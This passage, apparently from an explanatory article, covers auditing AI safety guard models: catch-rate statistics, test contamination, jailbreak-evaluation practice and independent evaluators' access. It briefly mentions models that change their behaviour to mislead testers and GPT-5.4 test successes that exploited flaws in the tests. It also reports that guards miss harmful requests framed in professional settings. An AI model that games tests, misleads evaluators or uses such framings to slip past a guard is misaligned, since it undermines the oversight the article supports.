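The guard computes one score per prompt, so running it three more times changes only one verdict. There is no judge to check, but the labels may be wrong. Two people relabel all 88 of the 880 prompts that the guard missed, mixed with a random 100 that it caught. They aren't told which are which. They find that 12 of the missed prompts and two of the caught ones are harmless under the company's policy. If 2% of all the caught prompts are harmless, the guard caught about 776 of 852 truly harmful prompts, or 91.1%. The published 91% was close to right partly by luck, because the copies had raised the score by about a point and the wrong labels had lowered it by about the same amount.

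The auditor removes the copied prompts from the training data and trains five new guards with different seeds. On the 880 prompts, the new guards average 89.6% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. With five runs, a sixth guard could by chance differ from that average by 1.8 points, so the company's 90.0% does not look like the result of a lucky seed. The new guards catch an average of 108 of the 120 copied prompts, compared with 118 for the original, so memorisation had added about ten catches.

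The company trained its guard on five public datasets. When the auditor retrains the guard with one dataset left out at a time, the catch rates on the omitted datasets are 88%, 84%, 79%, 73% and 61%. The dataset with the lowest rate consists mostly of requests in a professional setting, such as a supposed safety inspector asking how a poison works.

The auditor therefore collects two sets of new harmful prompts, each with 500 prompts, one in the direct style of the company's test and one with professional settings. The guard catches 445 of the direct requests (89%), which is within the agreed range, but only 310 of those with professional settings (62%). It also flags 60 of the 3,000 harmless prompts, more than the 51 the auditor had allowed.

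The auditor could defend this verdict:

> The guard caught 89% of 500 new harmful prompts written in the style of the company's test (95% interval 86% to 92%), which is consistent with the reported 91%. It flagged 2.0% of customers' harmless prompts (1.5% to 2.5%), compared with the reported 1%. It caught only 62% of 500 harmful requests in professional settings (58% to 66%). The auditor did not test the guard against people who adapt their prompts to its responses.

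An audit can agree with the company's figure without showing that the guard is good enough. A customer who needs a catch rate of at least 88% could not rely on this audit, because the interval for direct requests extends down to 86%.

The full report should give the verdict, the guard's version and threshold, the number of runs (including any the auditor discarded), what varied between runs, and which steps the auditor skipped.

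### More seeds or more prompts?

The best way to divide the budget depends on whether the claim is about one finished guard or the method that produced it. For a finished guard, the budget should go to new prompts, because retraining helps find faults but does not make the estimate of that guard's catch rate more precise.

A claim about the method needs both. If the auditor trains k guards and tests each on the same n prompts, the average catch rate has variance

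B/n + W/(nk) + S/k.

As in the formula for repeated answers, B is the variance between prompts and W is the average variance on the same prompt. Here, W comes from differences between guards' verdicts. S is the variance in the guards' true catch rates. More prompts reduce the first two terms, and more guards reduce the last two.

For a guard with a 91% catch rate and a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points between seeds on 1,000 prompts, B is about 0.046 and W about 0.036. Suppose training a guard costs $400, writing and labelling a prompt costs $4, and the auditor has $8,000. The table gives the 95% margin of error for four ways to spend the $8,000.

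| Guards trained | New prompts | Margin if all seeds are equally good | Margin if true catch rates have a standard deviation of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,900 | 1.3 points | 4.1 points |
| 5 | 1,500 | 1.2 points | 2.1 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.4 points | 1.9 points |
| 15 | 500 | 1.9 points | 2.2 points |

Five guards is a sensible choice if the auditor doesn't know how much the seeds matter, because it is close to the best option in both columns. If the auditor has an estimate of S, the best ratio of prompts to guards is approximately

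n/k = √(B × cost of a guard / (S × cost of a prompt)).

In the last column, this gives 107 prompts per guard, or about ten guards and 1,000 prompts. The formula leaves out W, which has little effect here.

These margins assume the variances are known. An auditor can estimate them by first training a few guards and testing them on the company's existing prompts, which requires no new labels. But a few guards will give only a rough estimate of S, and S may be larger on unfamiliar prompts.

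In its report AI 800-3 (2026), NIST proposes a more general method using generalised linear mixed models, which can estimate how difficult each test item is and how much of the variation comes from each source. NIST tried the method on 22 language models and three public benchmarks, and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. The trade site Executive Gov notes that this advantage depends on specifying the statistical model correctly. The three benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, so the report's error margins can't be applied to safety tests.

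### Guidelines for safety tests and the case against them

In a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Beyer and colleagues recommend that researchers who test attacks and defences use larger test sets, publish error margins, and stop choosing their own subsets of public datasets. In some papers, these subsets contain as few as 40 prompts. Using a subset saves one team money, but anyone who later wants a fair comparison has to rerun the older methods on the same subset.

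Researchers should also document small technical details. In one of the team's experiments, mishandling invisible whitespace reduced an attack's success rate by 28%. Leaving out the system message (the standing instructions that come before a user's prompt) lowered another success rate from 77% to 47%.

The team recommends comparing attacks at equal effort or equal success rates, since an attack with more attempts will usually look stronger. A paper on a defence should report the model's refusal rates on both harmless and harmful requests. The team prefers sampling several answers per prompt under realistic settings to taking a single answer at temperature 0.

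They also advise using more than one judge and checking about 100 answers by hand for each new attack or defence. When they compared two popular judges on 5.3 million answers, the measured success rates differed by up to 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models. A second judge can reveal such disagreements, but someone has to read the answers to find out which judge is right.

Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that larger test sets, which they favor, would make this research harder for small teams, because one well-known attack needs 256,000 passes through the model for each prompt. They also note that small tests can be enough to reveal a large effect, and that other researchers have demonstrated very successful attacks with only 50 prompts. In capability testing, a carefully chosen set of 100 questions closely approximated scores on a benchmark of more than 15,000.

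Fifty prompts are enough to show a large effect, such as a new attack succeeding on 45 of them when an old one succeeds on five. But they would leave a margin of error of about 8 percentage points around the hypothetical guard's 91%, which is too wide for choosing between two good guards. The 100-question result is less reassuring for safety tests, because a new defence may fail on different prompts from the models used to select the questions.

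Another objection is that language may be too ambiguous for any judge to measure harm consistently, so the field can only keep improving its judges. Beyer and colleagues also point out that image generation advanced quickly despite flawed measures. That is a good reason to continue research with imperfect tests, but it helps an auditor less, because a customer wants to know how well a particular product works now, and the field's later progress won't correct the audit.

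The team also raises the possibility that models change their behaviour to mislead testers. More prompts would not solve that problem, but they suggest that studying models' internal workings might help.

### What official and company guidance asks for

In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026), OpenAI asks evaluators to state which claim a test supports, exactly which system they tested, and how many attempts and tokens and how much time it had. They should also explain how they checked for problems that could distort the score. In one example, the estimated length of task that GPT-5.4 could complete fell from about 13 hours to 6 after reviewers excluded successes that exploited flaws in the tests.

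OpenAI wants safeguard tests to match the attacker named in the claim being tested. A company that claims its safeguards resist experts should let testers use the strongest credible attack within a stated budget. By this standard, even the 500 new prompts in professional settings would support only a narrow claim about the hypothetical guard, because nobody adjusted them to get past it.

OpenAI recommends using private or newly built tasks where possible. Its list of what to report includes the number of attempts allowed, but not repeated runs or error margins. An evaluator could therefore follow the whole list and publish a score from a single run without indicating how much it might vary.

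NIST's draft guide to benchmark testing, AI 800-2, gives more attention to statistics. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft names two sources of uncertainty, the randomness in a model's answers and the choice of test items. It treats the number of trials per item as a tradeoff between cost and certainty.

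The Princeton researchers think repeated runs should be a basic requirement. They tested 14 models from leading companies and ran each task five times. They argue that a single run can't distinguish a model that always fails the same tasks from one that fails different tasks each time, and that the first is easier to fix. This is a good reason to repeat tests of AI agents, but five runs of one trained copy of the hypothetical guard would add very little.

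The 2026 best-practice guidance from the international measurement network NAAIMES does not cover how to interpret results or how to test safeguards, even with automated tests of whether a model refuses. An auditor of a guard model would need other guidance for both.

### What evaluators can see and publish

Agreements between companies and evaluators mainly settle who can see what, and what they can publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October 2026 that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, would get employee-like access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto its findings. But Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive material, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal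 AI Tools* (2026).

The redactions can be substantial. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research, METR disclosed that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know that evidence is missing, but they can't check whether they would have drawn the same conclusions from it.

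OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Under the terms Transluce describes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff get six weeks with a handful of models, some of OpenAI's internal evaluations, and many transcripts from earlier runs. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can disclose which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions.

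Apollo Research has six people working at OpenAI for four months. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the limits of Apollo's work publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment.

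Transluce's published terms do not require repeated runs, error margins or new test data. The terms that Anthropic and METR have described concern access and publication, and do not require these practices either. Evaluators may still use all three practices, but readers have to check each report to find out.

Access could still improve audits. An outsider usually can't search a company's training data for test prompts or retrain its guard without them, but an evaluator inside the company might be able to do both. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators also need to see earlier stages of development, because tests of the finished model can miss problems that arose before release. Even with this access, an evaluator can run a test only once and report the result without a margin of error. Irene Solaiman, head of policy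 at the AI company Hugging Face, says in the EconoTimes report that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

### Public or private prompts?

Anyone can inspect a public test set, and outsiders have found wrong labels, duplicates and shortcuts in several. But developers can also train on public test sets. The developers of one Polish classifier accidentally trained on 899 of a test's 900 items. A private set is harder to train on, but its faults may go unnoticed because few people can inspect it.

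Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. Official testing is nevertheless using private data more often. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, beginning with models that process both images and text.

Private data can also make a test larger, and so more precise. Beyer and colleagues found that key results from a 2024 paper by Guan and colleagues would have been statistically inconclusive on public datasets alone. But outsiders can't check the private prompts for bad labels or an unusually easy mix.

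An auditor can get some of the benefits of both publishing the test prompts and keeping them secret. Before the test, the auditor publishes a hash of the file of new prompts, which is a commitment to those prompts that doesn't reveal them. Afterwards, the auditor releases a random sample and keeps the rest for another audit. If outsiders find five wrong labels in a sample of 100, they can estimate that between 2% and 11% of the labels in the whole set are wrong. When the auditor retires the set and publishes all of it, anyone can check that it matches the hash.

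The auditor should not release prompts that would themselves help someone cause harm. A second independent team could check the labels on those prompts under a confidentiality agreement.

Prompts also stop being private once the auditor sends them to a company's servers. Unless the company agrees not to keep them or train on them, the whole test may end up in the training data for the next version of its guard. An auditor who can run the guard on separate machines avoids this.

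### When the model changes before the audit

A company can update or withdraw a closed model at any time, so an auditor may test a different system from the one in the published evaluation, even if the name is the same. OpenAI's May guidance uses "configuration" to mean the exact system and test conditions. For a guard, the configuration should include the version, the threshold, any other filters around it, and the test dates.

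If the company won't reveal when it changes the system, the auditor can run the same 100 prompts at the start and end of the audit. A guard that computes fixed scores should give nearly identical results, so even a few changed verdicts would suggest an update. A chat model's answers vary more, and in the worst case that Larsen's results allow, the difference between two compliance rates on 100 prompts would have a standard deviation of about 3 points. A change of 10 points would then be hard to explain by chance, but an update that changed the rate by 2 points could go unnoticed.

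The best protection is an agreement that the company will keep the tested version available during the audit and for some time afterwards, so that others can repeat it. If the company has already withdrawn the model, a second team can't re-run the test, but it can still check the labels, the judge and the arithmetic if the original team saved every prompt, answer and score. The published number may be correct for the withdrawn model, but the auditor should not apply it to the replacement.

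Companies may also change a model because of the audit. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's September 2026 principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This time protects users from attacks that the report might otherwise reveal. But if the hypothetical company then trains its guard on the 190 professional requests it missed, the auditor should publish the 62% result under the old version's number and test the new version on different requests.
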